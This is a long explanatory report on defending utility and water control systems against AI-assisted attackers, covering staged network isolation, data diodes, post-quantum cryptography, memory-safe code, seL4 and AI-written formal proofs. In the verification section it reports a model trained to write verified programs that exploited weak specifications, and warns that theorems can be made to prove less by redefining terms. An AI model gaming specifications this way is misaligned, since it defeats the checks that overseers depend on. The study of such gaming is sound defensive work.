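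The company then identifies its critical customers, such as hospitals, waterworks and military bases, and sets a service target based on their needs. Whether the company can sustain three months of isolation depends largely on this target. If staff had to run a substation by hand, keeping one person on duty around the clock would take 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Staffing all 40 substations would take 168 people. If the critical customers need only 300 megawatts and eight substations can supply it, 34 people are enough.

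Next, the company groups its systems into zones by how critical and how exposed to attack they are. A protective relay that can black out a hospital should not share a zone with a server that managers use for weekly production figures.

The company can now map every connection to the vital systems. The map covers links to offices, vendors, cloud services and neighbouring utilities, including any that vendors use only in emergencies. It also shows where signals travel over somebody else's telephone line, mobile network or satellite. For each connection, staff record who owns it, what information it carries, whom to call about it and how long the company could manage without it. The last entry helps staff decide which links to cut early. A company can probably do without automatic production reports for weeks, but may need instructions from the grid operator within minutes.

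The remaining steps are to build points where staff can cut these connections, and then to write and test a plan for using them.

### Separate equipment and one-way links

A control network is physically separate if it shares no switches, routers, computers or other active equipment with other networks. Isolation is the ability to disconnect it and keep operating. For example, a plant with its own switches and a single cable to the office is separate, and staff can isolate it by unplugging the cable if the plant can run without what the cable carried. If the plant and the office share a switch, staff may be unable to disconnect them without stopping the plant. The agencies therefore treat separation as a precondition for physical isolation. They also want backup generators and batteries to be unreachable from the office network, because an intruder who can cut a plant's power can stop it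 without attacking its controllers.

Many operators divide a shared network with software instead. In a virtual local area network (VLAN), a switch labels the traffic of each group of devices and keeps the groups apart. Only the switch's settings separate the office network from the plant network, so an intruder who takes over the switch can connect the two. Large organisations may use software-defined networking, in which a central program configures many switches at once. This saves work, but anyone who controls the program can change the divisions on all of those switches.

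The Australian Signals Directorate calls VLANs and similar controls "minimally effective" at keeping vital systems apart and accepts them only as an interim step. Barriers between networks slowed the AI models in Booz Allen's tests but often did not stop them, so operators should not let the interim step become permanent.

Some information may still need to leave an isolated plant. It can be sent through a data diode, a device that carries data in only one direction. In a common design, the plant's side has a light source, the outside has only a light sensor, and a single optical fibre joins them. An outsider cannot send a command back through this link, whatever software or passwords they have, because the outside end has nothing that can transmit.

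Most network software needs replies, which a diode blocks. Two computers normally exchange a "handshake" before sending data, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations by dropping this handshake. Diodes therefore usually come with a computer on each side. The inner one sends the plant's software the replies it needs, and the outer one passes the data on. Because the outer computer cannot request a lost message again, the inner one may send several copies. If each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost, sending three reduces the chance of losing the message to one in a billion.

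A diode that only lets data out allows a vendor to monitor a failing pump but not to repair it remotely. The transmission company could use one to report its load to the grid operator, but would have to receive the operator's instructions by telephone.

### Disconnecting in five stages

Complete isolation is expensive, so the agencies recommend a plan that reaches it in stages. Their example plan, for a fictional company, has five stages. They let each operator choose its own triggers, and the ones in this table are only examples.

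| Stage | What the company cuts | Possible trigger | What staff must do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access for people working remotely | A government warning about attacks on electricity companies | Engineers travel to the site |
| 2 | Remote access from elsewhere on company premises | An intrusion at a similar company, or an unexplained office login | Engineers work in the control room |
| 3 | All links between office and control networks | A confirmed intruder in the office network | Staff carry or telephone the figures that managers need |
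| 4 | Less important links to other companies' control networks | A neighbour finds an intruder in its control systems | The companies coordinate by telephone |
| 5 | Every remaining outside link to the vital systems | An unexplained command or program change in the company's own controls | Staff take the grid operator's instructions by telephone |

The company can begin the early stages on weak evidence because they cost little. Suppose a successful attack would cost the company $20 million and that cutting the right link would prevent it. If stage 1 costs $5,000 a day in travel and delays, it is worth taking when the chance of such an attack that day exceeds 1 in 4,000. If stage 5 costs $500,000 a day, the chance has to exceed 1 in 40.

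The company also has to decide in advance who may give the order. If its managers need an hour to meet and agree on stage 3, an attacker as fast as the AI model in Booz Allen's 16-minute run would already be inside the control zone. If the intruder reaches the controllers before the company cuts the links, isolation ends control from outside but does not remove any programs the intruder left behind, so the company has to rebuild the affected systems while isolated.

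### How isolation fails, and how a test reveals it

An isolated plant can stop because of a service that nobody knew it was using. The most common hidden dependencies are shared logins, clocks and backups. The law firm Crowell points to another in its account of CISA's advice, which is that some recovery procedures need to contact a licensing server. A good test looks for specific signs:

| Weakness | What the test shows |
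|---|---|
| The office network checks logins | Staff cannot log in to control computers after a restart |
| Clocks take the time from the office or internet | Clocks drift apart, and alarms appear in the wrong order |
| The office network stores the backups | Staff cannot restore a spare controller when asked to |
| Removable drives carry malicious software | The scanning station misses a harmless test file, or its list of known threats is months old |
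| Systems miss their updates | A comparison with the vendors' current versions shows how far behind each device is |
| Neighbours lose contact | Nobody answers the emergency number, or telephoned instructions arrive too late |

A plant can pass a one-day isolation test and still fail near the end of a three-month isolation. A typical quartz clock may gain or lose about 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. If two computers lose their common time source and drift in opposite directions at that rate, they will be five minutes apart after 87 days, and by default the usual Windows login system will then start refusing logins. Engineers can look for such problems sooner by setting the clocks forward on a spare copy of the system, which will also reveal certificates and licences that are about to expire.

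Testing one site at a time can mislead too. Suppose two control rooms each rely on a login server in the other. Either one passes the test while the other stays connected, but both fail when the company isolates them together. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends periodic tests that isolate all vital systems. But a full test could cause the outage it is meant to prevent. The company can reduce this risk by practising the first three stages separately, then holding the full test in mild weather with someone at every substation ready to reconnect it.

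Removable drives become more dangerous during isolation because they are often the only way to bring in files. Investigators believe an infected drive carried Stuxnet, the malicious software discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, into equipment that had no internet connection. The station that scans the drives needs updates, which may not arrive during isolation. A harmless test file shows only that the scanner is running, so staff must also check the date of its list of known threats.

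Missed updates may cause no trouble until the plant reconnects, when attackers can reach months of unrepaired flaws. The exercise should therefore include a practice reconnection. If 60 devices each need a 40-minute update, one engineer needs 40 hours, so the company should allow a working week before it restores the links.

Other utilities may be isolating themselves at the same time. The agencies expect operators in a crisis to compete for vendors, fuel, chemicals and incident responders. Two companies can each pass their own test while relying on the same repair contractor, so neighbouring utilities should hold at least one exercise together to find out which one the contractor would help first.

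Staff also need to check that the network is isolated, because a forgotten radio link or a wrong setting can reconnect it without anyone noticing. They should test for connections in both directions between the control network and outside networks, and repeat the tests for as long as the isolation lasts. They should also keep a paper copy of the plan, since an electronic one may be on the network they have just cut off.

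### Sites that cannot disconnect

Many water utilities cannot fully isolate every site, according to WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026). A reservoir 30 kilometres from the plant, for example, needs a link. A utility with its own fibre-optic cable can reserve strands, or particular wavelengths of light, for its control systems. A utility that rents a line shares equipment with the telephone company's other customers, and CISA and its partners advise it to treat that company's network as hostile.

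Such a utility can put an encryption device at each end of the line. The sending device scrambles every message with a secret key and adds a code that depends on the key and the content. The receiving device rejects any message whose code does not match. An intruder inside the telephone company then cannot read or forge commands. The devices should pass only this encrypted traffic over the rented line, and staff should be able to change the devices' settings only from inside the control network.

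The agencies advise against relying on the encryption built into controllers and other OT devices. They do not explain why, but one advantage of a separate encryption device is that the utility can update or replace it without stopping a pump.

An encrypted link protects a control system less than unplugging the cable does. Encryption cannot stop an intruder from cutting the line, so the pump's PLC must be able to run safely on its last set point, and someone must be ready to drive to the site. It also does not protect against an attacker who has taken over a computer at either end, because the encryption devices will encrypt that computer's commands like any others.

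### When the cryptography is older than the attack

Both ends of an encrypted link use a shared secret key to scramble the data, usually with a cipher called AES. They agree on that key over an open line using public-key cryptography, which also lets a device check the digital signature on a message or file.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models they were testing had found weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that the companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They support a move to post-quantum cryptography, newer public-key standards that rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that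 the companies plan to move their own systems to it by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Nobody has publicly named the affected algorithms, so a utility cannot yet check whether its equipment is vulnerable. They are probably public-key algorithms, since the new standards replace those. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) also quotes him as saying that there is no immediate threat and that criminals are unlikely to be able to exploit the discovery. His assessment is reassuring for the next few months, but controllers stay in service for decades.

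On 30 November Anthropic published a much less serious result against the new standards, a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of them. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, the IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky explains that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs against those two standards' lowest security levels. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on AES, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher, so the attack does not affect systems in use. Neither result is a good reason for a utility to put off the new standards.

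Links are easier to repair, because the utility can replace the encryption devices at both ends and leave an old PLC in place. The way equipment verifies updates is harder to repair. A manufacturer signs each update with a private key that only it holds, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key. If an attacker could forge the signature, the device would accept the attacker's program as the manufacturer's own. The checking method may be built into a chip, where no software update can change it. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports an NSA warning on 2 December that this could force owners to replace hardware. Forged signatures matter less for the oldest controllers, many of which accept a new program without checking any signature.

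Buyers therefore need to think about this now, because the NCSC advises organisations to finish the highest-priority changes by 2031 and all of them by 2035. A controller that a utility buys in 2027 and keeps for 15 years will run until 2042. If its update check cannot change, the utility will have to replace it at least seven years early or accept the risk. In the United States, new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A water utility has no such duty, but it can ask for the same thing in its contracts. Eurasia Review's *The NSA’s Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* suggests that buyers make suppliers test and price a future change of algorithm before the sale, rather than accept a general promise of compatibility.

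The NSA also recommends buying equipment with spare memory and processing power, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Post-quantum cryptography needs more of both, and it sends more data. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, one of the new standards, is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. Over an old radio link that carries 9,600 bits a second, the new signature takes about two seconds to send and the old one about a twentieth of a second. A two-second delay on every command would be intolerable, but encryption devices normally need signatures only when they set up a connection, so many slow links should be able to handle the larger signatures.

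Equipment that cannot be changed may still be usable if it is isolated. The NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that owners cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Croucher (2026), in *America has a digital asbestos problem*, compares weak cryptography to asbestos because both are hidden almost everywhere and costly to remove. He thinks most weak cryptography needs attention right away, whereas builders could sometimes leave asbestos safely undisturbed. This is too pessimistic about control systems, because a forged update cannot reach an isolated controller over the internet. It could still arrive on a removable drive, so before installing an update, staff should compare it with a second copy that the manufacturer has delivered by a different route.

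## Building software that can be proved to resist intrusion

Even an isolated plant has to accept some data from outside, on a removable drive or over an encrypted line, and a flaw in the software that reads the data may let an attacker take control. The cheapest way to reduce this danger is to write the software in a memory-safe language, which rules out one large class of flaws. Least authority, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs, costs more and limits what an attacker gains from the flaws that remain. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that software meets a precise written specification, gives the strongest protection and has been by far the most expensive.

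### Languages that prevent memory errors

A pump controller might set aside 16 bytes of memory for a message and receive 20. If its program is written in C, still one of the most common languages for such devices, it may write the extra four bytes over whatever is stored next to the message. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can sometimes take over the program. In a related error, called use-after-free, a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, when that memory may already hold other data.

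Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent both errors. Rust's compiler, which turns the programmer's text into machine instructions, rejects code that could use memory after releasing it. The finished program also checks lengths as it runs.

Memory errors are still very common in older languages. Google's Chrome browser is written largely in C++, and one update in October 2026 fixed 353 flaws. *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (Arghire, 2026) counts 163 cases of memory corruption and 125 of use-after-free, together about 82 per cent of the total.

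Vander Stoep (2025) reports that the Rust code in Android, Google's phone operating system, has less than a thousandth as many memory flaws per line as the C and C++ code. Google had found one such flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. One flaw is a tiny sample, but even five would mean only one per million lines. People have also had longer to search the C and C++ code, though this can hardly explain a thousandfold difference. In 2025 memory flaws fell below 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time.

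A manufacturer can benefit from rewriting only part of its software. The modem in Google's Pixel phones runs tens of megabytes of C and C++. For the Pixel 10, Google replaced only the part that reads replies from the internet's address system, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*. This part is a parser, which turns incoming data into a form the rest of the program can use. DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study by the US military's research agency, reports that faulty parsers account for a significant fraction of successful attacks. The maker of a PLC could likewise start with the code that reads network messages.

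Rust does not prevent attacks that use a factory password or a command that the controller accepts from anyone. A Rust program may also stop when it detects an invalid length. That is much better than letting an attacker control the program, but if it runs a pump, a town may still lose its water.

### A program with a key to one file

Suppose a water utility has a small program that reads the log of tank levels and writes a summary for managers. An engineer runs it on the workstation that holds the PLCs' programs. On an ordinary computer, the summary program gets all the engineer's permissions, although it needs almost none of them. An attacker who finds a flaw in it can use those permissions.

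Under least authority, the program would start with no powers and receive only those its task requires. A capability-based system does this by giving the program capabilities that it cannot forge, each of which refers to one object and specifies what the holder may do with it. Here the program would get one capability for reading the log and another for writing the summary.

| What the attacker tries through the program | With the engineer's powers | With two capabilities |
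|---|---|---|
| Read the tank levels | Works | Works |
| Put false figures in the summary | Works | Works |
| Alter the log | Works | Fails, because the capability only allows reading |
| Read the password file | Works | Fails, because the program has no capability for it |
| Reprogram a PLC | Works | Fails, because the program has no capability for it |

A flaw in a reporting tool no longer puts the town's water at risk. The attacker can still mislead the managers, so operators should not use the summary to set pumps.

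All of this depends on the kernel, the central part of an operating system, which decides what each program may reach. If an attacker can exploit a flaw in the kernel, the capabilities give no protection. Researchers have therefore put much effort into seL4, a kernel with about 10,000 lines of C code. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains two of the security properties they proved. Authority confinement means that no program can gain more authority than the system's written policy allows. Integrity means that no program can change data unless the policy allows it.

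For example, if program A may only send messages to program B, A can change only itself, B's message buffer and whether B is waiting or running. B must still choose whether to act on each message, and the proof about the kernel doesn't cover whether that choice is sound.

### What a proof checker accepts

A small piece of Microsoft's code shows what a proof involves. Microsoft is gradually moving SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, from C to Rust. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified 16,700 lines of Rust, some of it already deployed and some experimental. One function, in the simplified form they use as an illustration, finds the remainder when x is divided by 3,329. Division is slow, so the function multiplies instead:

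q = 1,290,168 × x ÷ 2³², rounded down

remainder = x − 3,329 × q

If x is 5,000, q is 1 and the remainder is 1,671.

The specification is that for every whole number x below 6,658, the function finishes without an error and returns the correct remainder. Ho and colleagues check it with Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. After the routine steps, three proof obligations remain, meaning statements that someone must prove before Lean accepts the whole:

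- 3,329 × q is not too big for the computer's 64-bit numbers
- the subtraction never goes below zero
- the result equals the remainder

A person can prove all three in a few lines. For x from 0 to 3,328, q is 0, and for x from 3,329 to 6,657, q is 1. The product is therefore never more than 3,329 and never more than x. The result is x in the first range and x − 3,329 in the second, which is the remainder in each case.

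Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from fixed rules of logic, no matter who wrote it or how convincing it sounds. If a programmer deleted the condition that x is below 6,658, Lean would correctly reject the proof, since at x = 2,173,836 the function would try to subtract 2,173,837 and fail. Any verified code that calls the function must therefore include a proof that x is below 6,658.

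Testing could cover all 6,658 inputs in this case. But a function that accepts any 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. Testing a billion of them a second would take 585 years, whereas a proof covers them all at once.

The checker could contain a mistake. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. But only a small part of Lean does the checking, and programmers have written versions of that part in several languages, so one version can check another.

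### The helicopter experiment

The best-known test of these methods against attackers began in 2013, in DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. DARPA hired professional hackers to attack Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The hackers gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere they liked, although Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune.

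The researchers first practised their defence on a hobby quadcopter, rewriting about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. On the helicopter, they rebuilt the critical control and communication functions and installed seL4 on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. They divided that computer's software into partitions that could communicate only through approved channels. In the quadcopter version, the camera software and an ordinary Linux system shared one partition. A small trusted component checked the cryptographic proof of each command's origin and was the only route to the flight computer.

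The attackers had advantages that real attackers seldom have. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the attackers received all the design documents, analysis results, source code and finished programs. They spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA's team then gave them control of the camera partition, but they could not get out of it.

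In February 2017 the team repeated the test over Arizona while the helicopter was flying itself. The attacks came from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight. DARPA says two test pilots on board noticed no difference in how the aircraft handled.

These accounts come from the agency that paid for the work and the researchers who did it. One team's failure over six weeks, years before AI could search for flaws, would be modest evidence alone. It is more convincing alongside the proof, which explains why the attackers did not get out of the partition and does not depend on how hard they tried. The exercise did not cover some attacks, such as jamming the radio link.

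The design could help owners of old industrial equipment. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system with no comparable proof, which the researchers accepted because seL4 stood between it and the outside world. A utility could protect an old PLC by making a small seL4 computer its only connection to the network and having that computer check who sent each command before passing it on. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann recommended capability-based software, and this is a plausible way to extend it to controllers too old to run it themselves. But the arrangement fails if a vendor's modem connects to the PLC without going through the seL4 computer.

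Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the rebuilding. A control manufacturer could probably do the same once it had a verified kernel to build on.

### Proofs written by AI

The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years and runs to about 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). It covers 10,000 lines of code, so each person verified about two lines per working day, which is too slow for manufacturers of ordinary control software.

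AI has made the proofs much faster to write. According to the same essay, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in roughly 96 hours in February 2026. The essay's author, who had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand, gave guidance when the model got stuck but wrote none of the new proof. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, describes another AI-assisted proof that took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months. At the start of Microsoft's SymCrypt project, one part of an algorithm took about six months. An AI agent can now specify, write and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, and people need a few days to review it.

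These savings are large but hard to measure exactly. Two of the comparisons rely on the researchers' own estimates or memory, and Ho and colleagues give no figure for theirs because their other tools also improved.

The proofs have not become shorter. Ho and colleagues needed about 14 lines of Lean per line of Rust, against 20 lines of proof per line of C for seL4. *SafeJIT* (2026), which verifies a program down to its machine instructions on two types of processor, needed about 75. The cost depends on how much of this a person has to read. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), people review about 5,100 lines of specifications, roughly half of which restate the other half in a second language. Agents wrote the remaining 132,000 lines, which people do not need to trust.

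The largest example so far is the encryption software of the messaging app Signal. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Code system had verified the software's core in four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* explains that the system's agents worked on the compiled program, the instructions the processor runs, so the result does not depend on the compiler being correct. DeepMind also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure.

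About 6.5 million lines of Lean depend on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust. The proof also assumes that the lowest-level cryptographic components work, according to Libnanews' *Signal*, and doesn't cover the whole app. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that DeepMind had earlier verification by Signal to build on and has not disclosed the cost. A manufacturer therefore cannot yet use this project to estimate a budget.

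Galois' *High Voltage* describes a smaller project, closer to essential services. It plans to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, which sets up encrypted connections in the Linux operating system and protects some industrial control networks. Galois, a software research company, is using a mature set of proof tools, while its partner Math, Inc. attempts the same task in Lean. They aim to do in days or weeks what used to take years. If they fail, they will publish where the tools or the AI fell short. Success would directly help a utility that runs its control traffic over a rented line.

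### Success rates on whole programs

AI agents are now very good at proving single statements. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, tested them on 100 statements from existing software projects. Claude and GPT models in their developers' own coding tools proved 93 to 100 of them, for $68 to $157 in total. An earlier published attempt with Gemini 3 Pro proved 65. Some of the Claude and GPT proofs relied on other statements that the projects had left unproved, and under a stricter rule the scores were 82 to 89.

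Small models can also help with proofs. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained models small enough for a company to run on its own computers and combined them with older proof tools. The combined system proved up to 77.6 per cent of a test set of theorems from seL4. People had already written the specifications, and writing them is a large part of verification.

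Whole programs are harder to write and prove correct. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 software repositories, each a set of connected files, with specifications that people had checked. The agents had 90 minutes to write the code and prove every specification. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 repositories. Every agent failed on the same ten repositories, even when given finished code and asked only to write the proofs.

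The agent completed 63 per cent of the repositories, which averaged 63 specifications each. If every specification had an independent 87.3 per cent chance of success, the agent would complete a typical repository only about once in 5,000 attempts. The failures were therefore concentrated in a minority of repositories. Nine of the 16 unfinished repositories had more than ten specifications left. Ye and colleagues found that these often needed a shared fact about the whole program that the agent never discovered. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that agents were less likely to complete a proof that depended on many other parts of a repository.

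A manufacturer can expect an agent either to prove all of a component's properties or to get stuck on the hardest ones. Even if 87 per cent of the properties are proved, an attacker needs only one of the rest to be false, so the percentage does not measure how safe the component is.

Newer models would probably score higher on Vero. In Lwin's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed a connected proof of 233 files and 28,600 lines with some human guidance. But many control systems do several things at once, and Vero mostly leaves out such programs, so its results may be too optimistic for them.

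### Does a proof hold against any attacker?

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argued in 2017 that a proved property holds however intelligent the attacker is. They were right as a matter of logic. The proof about remainders covers every number below 6,658, and a more intelligent attacker can only choose a different number. An AI model searching the code will not find a flaw that the proof has ruled out. But people have to specify the right property, and the proof's assumptions have to be true.

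Suppose the maker of a dosing controller proves that the controller never commands the pump to add more than 1.2 kilograms of a chemical an hour. In the fictional town with the oversized pump, that amount gives a safe 2 milligrams per litre when water flow peaks during the day. If an attacker slows the flow to 100,000 litres an hour, the same amount gives 12 milligrams per litre, above the danger level of 10. The proof is still correct, but the maker should have limited the concentration instead of the hourly amount. When the specification is wrong, a more intelligent attacker again has an advantage, because it is more likely to notice the gap.

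AI can make wrong specifications more common, because a model may look for the easiest way to get a proof accepted. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that a model trained to write verified programs raised its success rate from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, partly by learning to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the tasks. After Tan removed the weak tasks and changed the training, the rate rose only from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. Lwin warns of a subtler trick, redefining a term such as "greatest" so that the theorem reads the same but proves less.

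People therefore need to control the specifications. Swarat Chaudhuri, a DeepMind researcher on the Signal project, opposes letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to taking an exam you wrote yourself. Human review can still miss errors. Ye and colleagues found several in Vero that had passed review, and letting agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy helped find them.

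Proofs about software also assume that the processor and memory work as their manuals say, and faulty hardware can break this assumption. Researchers have known since 2014 that reading some memory chips very rapidly can change neighbouring data, which would let a program alter something it has no capability for. The seL4 proofs do not cover timing channels, in which one program obtains a secret by measuring how long another takes. This matters to a water utility if the secret is the key that authenticates commands.

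A proof gives no protection against deceived staff. Someone posing as the vendor may persuade an operator to enter a dangerous setting, and the software will follow its specification and accept it. An attacker with a stolen account can enter the setting directly. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give the aircraft any command, even one that destroys it, and saw no straightforward remedy if an attacker took over that user's identity.

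Utilities can guard against valid but harmful commands better than an air force can. An air force may have a reason to destroy its own aircraft, but no water operator needs a dose of 60 milligrams per litre. The manufacturer can put a maximum dose in the specification, so that the controller refuses anything higher, whoever orders it. But the specification cannot forbid staff from switching a pump off, because they sometimes have to. An attacker with a stolen account could still cut off the water, so the utility needs people who can restart the pumps by hand.

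*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, a 2026 essay by one of Lean's developers, describes how Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. Claude first produced a readable version, which passed the original library's tests. It then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. A program that copied the data without compressing it would also satisfy this theorem, so the tests are needed to rule that out. Work on a faster version, with a proof that it behaves identically, was still under way.

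*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which another Claude agent attacked the program with its proofs removed, without knowing that anyone had verified it. In about 19 hours, the agent ran nearly 106 million automated tests and found no memory flaws in the verified code. It found two bugs elsewhere. One, in the unverified part that opens archives, let a malformed file crash the program. The other was a memory flaw in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses.

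The 106 million tests are strong evidence that verification works where people apply it, but an attacker can target the unverified parts. If the program had been running a pump, the crash alone could have stopped the pump. The runtime flaw affected every version of Lean until then, so verified programs from many suppliers could have failed together. The 2017 claim therefore holds only when an attacker can do no more than send inputs to the verified software, and the hardware and all the supporting code work as the proof assumes.

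### Choosing what to verify first

Small utilities will not write proofs, but a manufacturer can do it once for all its customers. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that several companies are building AI systems to verify software in hours or days. Even so, people will have to choose the properties and read the specifications, so a manufacturer should begin where a small proof prevents a large harm:

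1. Write down one thing that must never happen, starting with the worst consequence.
2. Check whether a physical device can prevent it more cheaply. If so, fit the device and return to step 1.
3. List every component that could make it happen, including the kernel, and mark those that receive data from outside.
4. Change the design so that as few components as possible could make it happen, and confine the rest to partitions.
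5. Of the components that still could, start with one that receives outside data and has a specification that a plant engineer can understand. If several qualify, choose the smallest.
6. Before anyone starts the proof, ask the engineer to think of a disaster that the specification would allow.
7. Test the finished system, especially the unverified parts, and run the proof checker again after every change.

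Suppose a manufacturer is designing a small computer to sit between the network and an old dosing PLC. The computer must ensure that no network message raises the dose above 8 milligrams per litre. The sizes in the table are invented, except for the kernel's.

| Component | Lines of code | Could it break the rule? | What the manufacturer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays and reports | 300,000 | No, once confined | Puts it in its own partition |
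| Message parser | 4,000 | No, because the command check comes after it | Rewrites it in Rust |
| Command check | 1,500 | Yes | Verifies it first |
| Kernel | 10,000 | Yes | Uses seL4 on a processor that its proof covers |

The manufacturer has to verify only the 1,500 new lines, about 0.5 per cent of the total. This would take three person-years at the speed of the original seL4 project, but Galois hopes to verify almost as much code in days or weeks.

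In step 6, the engineer might point out that the command check calculates the dose from a flow sensor. If an attacker can falsely raise the flow reading, the check will approve a dangerous dose. The manufacturer can connect the sensor directly to the small computer so no network message can change the reading. The sensor may still fail by accident, so the plant should also keep a mechanical low-flow switch.

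## Using the strongest AI to repair flaws before attackers find them

Manufacturers will take many years to replace old software with verified code. Until they do, somebody has to find and repair the old software's flaws one at a time. AI models have become very good at finding these flaws, but an attacker with the same model can search for them too, so defenders need to find and repair them first.

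AI companies try to give defenders a head start by delaying the release of a capable model or limiting who can use it, so that selected defenders can find and fix flaws first. Holding the model back only postpones the danger unless defenders use it to find flaws and then install the fixes. A list of unfixed flaws does little to protect systems, and it would help any attacker who stole it.

### How long the head start has to be

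Counting from the day defenders first use the model, a fix arrives in time if

D + C + P + I < H

where D is the time it takes to discover the flaw, C the time to confirm and report it, P the time to write and release a patch, I the time to install it and H the length of the head start.

AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. Suppose H is 120 days, the low end of that range. A company that runs a web service controls its own servers and can install a patch in a day. A water utility might be able to update its PLCs only during one planned outage a year, and the manufacturer may first need 60 days to build the patch into the controller's software and test it. The times in the table are illustrative.

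| Step | Web service | PLC with one outage a year |
|---|---|---|
| Discover the flaw (D) | 20 days | 20 days |
| Confirm and report it (C) | 10 days | 10 days |
| Write and release the patch (P) | 14 days | 74 days |
| Install it (I) | 1 day | 0 to 365 days |
| Total | 45 days | 104 to 469 days |

The web service is safe with 75 days to spare. The PLC's patch is ready on day 104, so it can be installed in time only if the outage falls in the next 16 days. If the outage is equally likely to fall on any day of the year, the chance of that is 16 in 365, or about 4 per cent. A head start of seven months would raise the chance to 29 per cent, and the utility would need a head start of more than 469 days to be certain of installing the patch in time.

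The head start can also end early. Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the patched version of a program with the old one, which is much easier than finding it from scratch. In the data Mayoral-Vilches cites, the median exploit in 2025 appeared on the day the flaw became public. If the flaw is in a library that the web service and the PLC share, the library's patch comes out on day 44, and attackers can study it for 60 days before the PLC's manufacturer has a fix for the utility. The patch that protects the web service may therefore make the PLC less safe for a while. The utility can block the attackers' route to the flaw by disconnecting the PLC from outside networks until the outage.

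### Who gets the model first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, saying the software industry needed time to prepare. The programmer Willison (2026) accepted this reason in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic gave access to members of Project Glasswing, which aims to give defenders a head start, according to the company's *Project Glasswing*. Eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received the model, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse.

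None of Anthropic's eleven initial partners runs a power grid or a waterworks. Starting with them was sensible, since one repair by Microsoft protects millions of customers. Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure* reports that in June Anthropic added about 150 partners in more than 15 countries, including operators and suppliers in power, water and healthcare.

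These later partners may have had little time with the model before others could use it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. By those dates, the launch partners had two to three months with it before the hold ended, and partners who joined in June had a few weeks at most.

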